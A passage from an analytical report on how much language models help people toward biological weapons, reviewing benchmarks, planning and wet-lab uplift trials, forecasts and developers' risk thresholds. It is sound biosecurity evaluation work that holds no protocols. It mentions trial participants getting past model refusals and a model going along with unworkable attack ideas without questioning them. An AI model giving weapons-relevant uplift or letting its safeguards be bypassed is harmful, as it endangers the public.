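Even a perfect filter can remove only what somebody has written down, and a model may be able to infer some of the rest. *Connecting the Dots* gave GPT-3.5 about 5,000 examples for each of five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, without naming them. The model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also identify what people there were likely to eat, which required combining the city's identity with what the model had already learned.

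In other experiments, models worked out simple mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, or judged from individual tosses whether a coin was biased. In one test, they had to identify which two functions had generated a set of examples without labels, and they performed poorly, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

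The researchers called this ability unreliable and thought that models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that mattered for safety. The training sets in their experiments also gave models far more help in inferring the missing facts than an ordinary corpus would. The results make it unwise to assume that removing a sentence from the training data always prevents a model from learning the fact, but they don't show that a model can reconstruct a secret method, which would be much harder.

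Later studies have found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which researchers trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-takers, although the training never used that word. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies whether models can use facts from earlier training to explain patterns they see later. It also discusses experiments in which models learned more from a source that later evidence supported than from one it contradicted.

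That last ability matters for offenders' writing because so much of it is wrong. A model might learn to discount an unreliable manual if enough accurate chemistry texts contradicted it. This would be much harder with a trick that only criminals know, because the training data would contain little independent evidence about which version works.

### When a model can look things up

A model does not have to remember a fact if it can read it while answering. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and gave their filtered models the relevant abstract with each question. The models had never learned the subject, but they could understand and use the facts in the abstracts, and they did well.

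Many current models can search the web, so rarity in the training corpus is a weaker barrier than it was for BLOOM. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model a search system made it less dependent on how often a fact appeared in training, although the search system did somewhat worse on rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without a model, which limits how much the model adds. The model may still save someone the work of finding the right page and understanding it, which is where Stenersen thought most hobbyist bomb-makers got stuck.

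Searching cannot recover what never reached a public page, such as the private messages in the 2011 bomb-making course.

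## What written tests show about weapons-relevant knowledge in models

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of fairly small models, and the largest models may know much more. Researchers mostly use written tests to find out how much the largest models know, and nearly all of these tests are about biology.

In a question set, a model answers without human help, and researchers compare its score with specialists' scores. In an uplift trial, people answer questions or draw up plans, some with a model and some with only the internet. Uplift is how much better the people with the model do.

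A question set measures what a model has learned from text more directly than an uplift trial does, provided the model can't search the web while it answers. An uplift trial better reflects the real danger, because a malicious user has to ask useful questions and notice bad answers, but its results are harder to interpret. If access to a model makes no difference, the model may know too little, refuse to answer, or know a great deal that the user failed to draw out. Participants with only internet access may also have found the same material themselves.

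### The planning trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial that RAND ran with language models from the summer of 2023. Teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack in four fictional scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

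Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then rated each plan's biological feasibility, *b*, and operational feasibility, *o*, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws). The overall score was √(*b* × *o*), so a plan that scored 9 for biological feasibility and 1 for operational feasibility would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5. This rule is sensible because an attack must be feasible on both counts to succeed.

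Access to a model made no statistically significant difference. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time, and that the models' troubling answers mostly matched what was already online. But only four teams worked without a model, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described an extra team that joined the RAND study partway through, after some other teams had struggled to get past the models' refusals. Its members knew language models well but had no background in biology or in planning operations. Their average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND's researchers took this to suggest that a team's make-up matters more than whether it has a model. It could also mean that most teams got much less information from the models than the models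 contained, although this team may simply have been unusually able.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five tasks covering different stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which group they came from. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

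That verdict depends on a disputed statistical correction. When researchers make many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck, so OpenAI required stronger evidence for each one. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant had it been the only comparison, and Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction for this reason. Their objection is reasonable, because missing a real effect in a trial meant to give early warning does more harm than raising a false alarm. OpenAI made much the same argument about statistical significance.

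The larger gain among experts is also hard to interpret. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. The students may have gained less because they knew less biology or because they had a less helpful model.

OpenAI also scored the answers for completeness, to check whether they included the tacit details needed for each key step. Experts gained 0.82 points and students 0.41, but again neither gain was statistically significant. Even these gains may partly reflect length, because models tend to write long answers and people who search the web often don't note down everything they find.

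The participants' search histories may be more informative than their scores. OpenAI's researchers found that detailed methods and troubleshooting advice, some of it in scientific papers, were easier to find online than they had expected. Since bioterrorism is still rare, they suspected that the main obstacle was usually something other than information, such as expertise or access to a laboratory. If they are right, a model that only repeats this material would add little to the danger.

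### Questions that experts find hard

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) provided stronger evidence that models have specialist knowledge. Its questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Troubleshooting questions are a good way to look for know-how that rarely reaches print, because published methods describe how the work should go, and people learn how it fails by doing it many times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer model, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions require an image.

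Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used a version of the test that is hard to pass by guessing. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must select all the true ones and no false ones. A random guess would be right about once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

Virologists scored only about 22% on the test, although they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except a language model or a colleague's help. The leading reasoning model of the time outscored 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialities.

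Models have improved since then. Anthropic gives newer results in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which is the company's published account of how it tested the model. The table combines these results with those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Who answered the Virology Capabilities Test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists | about 22% |
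| Novices with models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% |

Anthropic gave its models search tools and reported the highest score from several versions, so the last two scores don't measure only what the models had learned. The gap between those scores and the experts' is still too large to dismiss.

This test measures the know-how of ordinary virologists, who acquired it lawfully and have good reason to discuss it with colleagues and students. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything that only offenders know. But it is a serious problem for the defenders' claim about method, since a user with bad intentions can draw on the same knowledge. The models probably learned most of it from scientific writing, as O'Brien and colleagues' smaller models did. How the best models learned the less published parts is uncertain.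 They may have combined remarks scattered across many papers or worked out the answers from general principles, and reinforcement learning may have helped.

A question set can test only what people can put into words, because somebody has to write down the correct answers. The results therefore support Brent and McKelvey's view that people can write down much so-called tacit knowledge, though the two also criticise existing benchmarks as inadequate. Even a perfect score would leave manual skill untested.

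### Novices with models, and models alone

A model may hold knowledge that its users cannot get at, so Zhang and colleagues tested how much reaches them. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single longer computer task, either with models or with only the internet. The models available included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

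Overall, the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so novices with models still got most of their answers wrong.

Four of the eight question sets had expert scores for comparison, and the same novices, using models, outscored the experts on three. One was the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their possible use in weapons. Novices with models scored 41.3%, experts 31.0% and novices with only the internet 10.4%. Experts still did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. The experts could not use models and had tighter time limits, so the results do not mean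 that a novice with a model knows more than an expert with one.

On several tests, models working alone scored higher than novices who used models. A model alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of novices with models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, a model alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. Novices with models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model alone. However, this result deserves less weight because a few participants had found that exam's questions posted in full online.

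The novices apparently trusted the models too little. More than four in five tried to check what a model told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Checking is generally a good habit, but it hurts beginners when it leads them to overrule a correct answer.

Participants were also poor judges of their own accuracy. When those with models reported being 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for those without. Someone who followed such a wrong answer in a laboratory could lose weeks of work and not understand why. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that inexperienced users cannot tell good guidance from bad therefore seems justified, even though the models' guidance has improved greatly.

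In one long virology task, all the novices received the published paper that described the central method. Those with access to models scored slightly lower than those without, at 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the novices could read the method in the paper instead of having to search for it. If so, much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right source. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

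Refusals were otherwise uncommon. About 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a serious failure of current protections. This may be less alarming because many of the questions were about legitimate laboratory work, which a model would have had little reason to refuse. Still, someone with harmful aims could ask the same questions.

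The written results come from only ten people, who knew when they were using a model and were paid by the hour. The differences on the question sets are so large that these limitations probably don't fully explain them, but ten people are too few to represent the range of people who might misuse a model. The tests also took place entirely on a computer, so finding out whether the novices could have used their correct answers requires a laboratory trial like the one with 153 participants.

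### Can biologists write a complete plan?

Answering separate questions is not much like carrying out a project, so Anthropic has also asked people to write whole plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early version, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, such trials found a notable benefit and contributed to the stricter protections that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. The institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, so it evidently did not count the 2024 GPT-4 trial.

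To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a virus that is difficult to work with but already covered in published research. Graders used a 96-point scheme that included 18 critical points, and a mistake on any one would make the whole procedure fail. Six biologists had only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve used Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards.

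The protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet group. Summaries of the trial disagree about the overall scores. At least one reports 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, but *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, puts the control group at 0.27. The count of critical failures is safer to use because it appears in the card's text, and it is also closer to what matters in practice.

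No one produced a complete protocol. The best had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. An average of 4.3 failures means about 76% of the 18 critical points were right. If each point had an independent 76% chance of being right, all 18 would be right less than 1% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, and a good scientist would find and correct some of them in the laboratory. But the calculation illustrates how a plan can improve greatly and still be far from working. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at an average below 1.8 failures.

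The trial was also too small to measure modest differences between models. In an earlier trial with a slightly longer timetable, people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the later group did with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse at biology. With about ten people in each group, a few unusually strong or weak participants can shift the average.

Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols by itself, using extra software tools. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, and each scored at least as well as the middle of the group that had worked with the model. So even people with doctorates in biology seem to have added little to what the model could write alone. Anthropic cautions that there would still be a considerable gap between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

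In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. When a participant proposed an idea that could not work, the model sometimes elaborated on it without questioning the premise. A model can make this mistake even if it has read everything relevant to the plan.

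Specialists who tested the model saw much the same combination. The typical expert rated its help at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved meaningful time. Two of the biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several said the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that it might only seem this way because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field, which is a good reason not to rely on users' opinions of how much a model has taught them.

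### Where developers set the threshold

Developers use these tests to decide how much protection a model needs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level in its own safety framework.

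Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree obtain and use known types of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert members, and novel weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19.

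In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2, mainly because the model's scientific and strategic judgement was weak. In June it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. On its page for the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still warns that models as capable as Mythos Preview have biological abilities that people could misuse to create dangerous weapons.

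Treating a model as having reached CB-1 is a decision to apply safeguards when the available tests can no longer rule out that a science graduate could build a weapon with it. It does not mean anyone has shown that a graduate could, since no responsible researcher could run that experiment.

Question sets now contribute little to decisions about the higher threshold. They are most useful while models fail them, since a model that doesn't know the basics of a field can't teach them. Once models beat the experts, developers learn almost nothing new from a few more points. Anthropic left several tests out of the Mythos Preview card because an earlier model had already reached the limit of what they could measure. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR found that most of the case depends on exercises run by people, in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level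 ideas and well-calibrated technical advice.

Those exercises are expensive and involve few participants, and their results depend heavily on what the graders consider feasible. The company that wants to release the model usually pays for the exercises. Walsh points out that this creates at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, but that independent researchers may not be able to get the unreleased or modified models they would need to run the exercises themselves.

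## What laboratory trials show about turning text into skill

Few researchers have tested whether a language model helps untrained people do laboratory work, and most of their studies were either very short or had no more than about ten participants. The main exception is a trial from the summer of 2025.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial. Most participants were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques, though about half came from biological subjects.

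An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, so refusals are a less likely explanation for weak results than they were in the planning trials of 2024. Both groups first had four hours of training in using language models.

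Together, the five tasks resembled the laboratory work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. Participants began with a warm-up in handling very small volumes of liquid. They then did three core tasks, which were keeping cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus, and finished with a measurement task.

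Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out what the equipment did and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions but could not study the subject at home. They could read online forums but could not post on them, or email or message anyone for advice. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

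One of the three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted their funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered their main measure and statistical plan before learning which participants had used models, which limited their ability to choose an analysis that favored a preferred result.

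### Four people against five

The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table combines the test results from Hong and colleagues with the success rates from the team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

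| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |

Each P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its P value is below 0.05, so even the cell-culture result just misses. The tests were also one-sided, so they covered only a benefit from the models. A two-sided test would have required stronger evidence of a benefit to reach significance.

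People with models also did better on other measures of cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Hong and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so one significant result among many could be luck. But all the cell culture results were better with models, so a modest benefit seems more likely than not.

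The model group led in virus production partly because more of its members were eligible to attempt it, since participants first had to succeed at cell culture. Among those eligible, about 26% succeeded with models and 21% without (calculated from the published rates).

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a single analysis. Their method uses the results of each task to refine the estimates for the others, and it allows for some people being better at every task. They estimated that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. At that ratio, if 20% of novices could do a task using only the internet, about 28% could do it using the internet and a model. The interval includes 1, which would mean no benefit, but they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

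Models also seemed to help people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, evidently from a different way of counting.) The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four. If more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to lead at every later step too. A separate analysis of how far people got put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is reasonable evidence that models help beginners get started, which is where Stenersen thought most hobbyist bomb-makers failed.

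### Ten employees at Los Alamos

Models appeared more helpful in a much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and five could also use o1, an OpenAI model older than most of those in the Active Site trial. All ten attempted the same common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria.

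Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After those who had failed tried again, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed the intended product in samples from three people with the model and two without it.

These numbers are too small to show whether the model helped. If it made no difference, a first-attempt lead of at least three to one would still occur about a quarter of the time (calculated from the counts). Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, so we don't know how many would have finished by themselves. Romero-Severson and colleagues call it a pilot and say only that the results are consistent with a benefit.

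The observations of how people worked are more informative. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch them through a camera. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had no red button. Most people found the voice and video distracting and went back to reading. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this error, but its replies were so long that reading them slowed the work. A model that has learned about laboratory equipment in general may have little information about the user's particular machine. Kenney calls this kind of local knowledge mētis.

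Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend testing people on a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because otherwise there is little room for improvement. The core tasks in the Active Site trial nearly met this standard, which is partly why its main result was hard to interpret. When only a few people succeed in either group, a trial can detect only a very large effect from the model. Counting intermediate steps, as both teams did, is a better solution than making the task harder.

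### What forecasters expected

Many people expected models to help much more than they did. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 specialists and experienced forecasters to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

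| Who made the forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts of the other 30 respondents, who were biosecurity experts, fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

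Virologists were the most optimistic group of forecasters about beginners, with or without AI, even though they know how difficult the work is. Perhaps they no longer noticed how much of their own skill came from practice, which would fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of expertise, in which scientists do essential things without being aware of them. But there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are noisy.

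The survey also asked for the probability that, in 2028, humans would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 77 respondents, 65 answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

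This is a small change in absolute terms, given how wrong most of the forecasts had been. The respondents evidently did not see beginners' lack of laboratory skill as the main barrier to an outbreak, though they did regard it as relevant. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without, they gave a median risk of 0.7%. They expected 7% of the model group to succeed with models from 2026, rising to 11% in 2030.

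These risk estimates are opinions about an extremely rare event, so there is no long record to check them against. They are useful mainly for showing that informed people think the trial should slightly lower our estimate of the danger.

### Was the trial too small?

The models may have shown so little benefit for several reasons, and the trial's size is the easiest to check. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The actual success rates were lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

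The success rate in the model group was 0.79 times that in the internet group, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial was designed to detect a ratio of about 2.15, which the main result does not rule out because it falls inside that interval. The result is much stronger evidence against a large absolute improvement. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of models, far short of the 21.6-point improvement the trial was designed to detect or the 15 points forecasters expected.

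Individual talent added to the uncertainty, because the main result could have looked quite different if one or two able participants had been in the other group. Based on the success rates for each core task, only about 1% of the internet group and 2% of the model group would have completed all three if success at one were unrelated to success at the others. The actual figures were several times higher, partly because nobody could produce the virus without first growing cells, but probably also because a few able people succeeded at everything. Participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture, which is consistent with this explanation.

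The numbers were too small to show that models were useless, but that probably doesn't explain why there was no dramatic effect. If models could reliably turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, 77 people would have been enough to show it.

### Was the skill missing from text?

Another possible explanation, based on the argument from practice, is that the models described the work correctly but their users lacked the manual skill and trained eye to do it.

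Participants' opinions partly support this. In both groups, more people named YouTube as helpful than named any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text does. The comparison slightly understates how helpful participants found the models, because their votes were split among several models while YouTube had no close rival. The YouTube result also shows that people can learn some skills that are hard to put into words from a recording, without meeting the person who has them.

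The results for individual tasks are harder to reconcile with the argument from practice. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which depends heavily on touch, careful habits and visual judgement that people traditionally learn from a mentor. By that argument, the task should have been close to impossible without one. It was also the task on which models seemed to help most. The model group did slightly worse than the internet group at molecular cloning, which depends more on analysing sequences and choosing the right materials, skills that people can put into words completely.

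This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of manual skill were the only problem. Some of the difficulty clearly arose before anyone touched a sample. People with AI models submitted their first requests for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Cloning also requires work at the bench, so many of those who chose correctly may still have failed for lack of manual skill.

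### Bad answers and missed opportunities

Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials for cloning. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in Hindustan Times, quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would quickly give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Their analysis of the participants' conversations, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with RAND, found that incorrect advice was common. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, including in a case where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method.

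If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial is less reassuring than it looks, because developers can correct a model's mistakes in the next release. A lack of practice will remain an obstacle for longer, at least until machines do the manual work. But better advice will help only as far as people can follow it, and nobody can tell from old conversations how many participants would have succeeded with perfect guidance.

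Users may also not have used the models well. Zhang and colleagues found that, on written tasks, models alone often outscored novices using them. In the laboratory, some people hardly used the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy or what a machine is for.

Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that heavier use would not have helped, because people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for advice, which would make heavy use look less effective than it is. The trial also had too few participants to rule out a moderate benefit.

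It is hard to separate the effects of bad answers from those of poor use, because an experienced biologist might have noticed an unsuitable recommendation, asked a more precise question and got a correct reply. The participants with models seem to have learned to be cautious. Between the second and the last week, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

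These explanations could all be true. The trial was too small to measure a modest benefit, and there is better evidence that bad advice kept the benefit from being large than that missing manual skill did. How much each contributed is uncertain, because nobody gave a comparable group of beginners advice that experts had checked.

### Both groups had the written record

The trial measured how much a model helps people who can already use the internet, which is different from how much know-how text contains. Both groups could read scientific papers, textbooks, manufacturers' instructions and forum discussions. Equal results could therefore mean either that the necessary knowledge was easy to find online or that it was missing from both the internet and the models.

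The internet group's results are better evidence about the written record. Five people completed all three core tasks in at most 156 hours of work, with no teacher or supplied method, and they were not allowed to ask anyone questions. Forty-two succeeded at cell culture. The public record, if we count videos, contained enough for those people to succeed. This weakens any general claim that laboratory skill passes only from person to person, but the low overall success rate shows that few beginners can acquire it quickly from public sources.

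Because a malicious person already has a search engine, research on misuse should usually measure the added benefit of a model. But that measurement doesn't test the defenders' claim that dangerous methods are missing from text. To test that claim, researchers would need to vary what the text contains, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they filtered the training data, or add a group that had neither the internet nor a model.

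The subject of the trial matters too, because growing cells is ordinary, lawful work. Universities teach it, companies publish instructions for using their products, and students film themselves doing it. Burglars and smugglers leave no comparable record, so we should expect both search engines and models to be less useful for learning most criminal crafts.

The effect on the gap between them is less obvious. If useful details about a crime were scattered across court reports, news stories and lawful technical writing, a model that could put them together might add more to a search engine than it did in this trial. A model would have nothing to add if the details had never been published. So one can't apply the estimate of 1.42 from laboratory biology to burglary, fraud or bomb-making.

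Even for biology, the trial covers only part of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up equipment or hide what they were doing. They completed separate tasks instead of carrying one project from beginning to end, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. These conditions made success easier. Other conditions made it harder than it would be for a determined person, who could work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask strangers for help under a false pretext.

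### People who already have some skill

Critics of the trial's focus on beginners argue that people with partial training can make better use of a model's advice, so a dangerous model would probably help them first. By the time a trial detected a large benefit for beginners, more experienced people might have been getting one for years. Aum Shinrikyo's attempted biological attacks give this argument some support, since the group employed trained scientists.

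The counter-argument is that beginners far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 100 million people, of whom 100,000 are trained biologists, and that one person in a million in either group wants to cause mass death. That makes about 100 dangerous beginners and a one-in-ten chance of one dangerous biologist. Biologists would then be the greater threat only if each was about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a beginner. That is impossible for the core tasks, because roughly 6% of beginners completed them, so even a biologist who always succeeded would be only about 17 times as likely to do so. It may well be possible for a complete weapon, since a beginner's chance could be close to zero. Both groups therefore deserve study, but a trial of beginners is weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained person.

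A project by OpenAI gives some idea of that value. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), the company describes how GPT-5 improved a standard cloning procedure on a harmless test system. The work went in rounds:

1. The model proposed eight to ten variations on the procedure.
2. Scientists carried them out and measured how well each one worked.
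3. The model received the best results and used them to propose the next set.

The scientists gave the model no ideas of their own. After five rounds and a separate one-round search for improvements to a later stage, the best combination of changes was 79 times as efficient as the original procedure. Most of the gain came from one simple change to the later stage. The more inventive change, which OpenAI believes nobody had used as a practical method before, improved efficiency about 2.6-fold.

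Cloning was also the task on which the Active Site beginners with models did slightly worse than those without. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI started from a working procedure and wanted to make it more efficient, whereas the beginners had to get a procedure to work at all. But it suggests that the same kind of model can be much more useful when someone competent does the bench work and reports the results accurately. The model also did more than repeat its training data, because it used experimental results that weren't in that data.

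The figure of 79 warrants caution. OpenAI was testing its own model, and it did not report how much a team of biologists would have improved the procedure in the same number of rounds. Many of the variations that looked best in the first measurements did less well when the scientists retested them. The company also says the improvement is specific to its test system.

OpenAI's partners then built a robot that could read a written procedure and carry it out. The robot reproduced most of the relative improvement from one of the model's early suggestions, but its absolute yield was about a tenth of that of human scientists. OpenAI lists the subtleties of handling cells by hand among the things the robot needs to improve, so the written procedure did not capture all of the scientists' skill.

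### Trials that lag behind the models

The trial used models that are now old. Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the 39. No comparable trial of beginners using models from 2026 appears to be public, although Active Site intends to repeat its study. The evidence that newer models give better advice therefore comes from written tests and reanalysed conversations, not from laboratory results.

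One of the trial's researchers writes in a post for METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, that four leading models came out while the trial was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, which is too short for a careful trial. The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict what people can do.

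The trial cost $1.9 million, somewhat less than METR's figure for one leading set of written biology questions and more than its estimate for another. According to the post, money is a smaller obstacle than finding capable staff, since four people had to work on the study for over a year. Trials with experts would be harder still, because experts range from recent graduates to professors and differ more from one another than beginners do. Researchers might therefore have to compare each expert's work with and without a model.

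METR also warns that a trial may underestimate the danger outside the laboratory, because its result depends on both the model and the user's skill with it. People may learn to use models better, and other companies may build tools that make models easier to use. A result that was accurate for beginners in August 2025 could become too low even if the models never changed.

Waiting for the next trial is reasonable only if a developer can still act on a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards after release, but it cannot take back copies of a model it has published for download. The post therefore recommends that developers build and test safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

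## What offenders have got from models, and how hacking differs

The volunteers in the laboratory trials had lawful aims, but since the start of 2025 police and journalists have also been able to read some of what violent offenders asked chatbots. In each case, we can ask whether the model provided anything a search engine would not have, and whether its help changed the outcome.

### Two bombings in 2025

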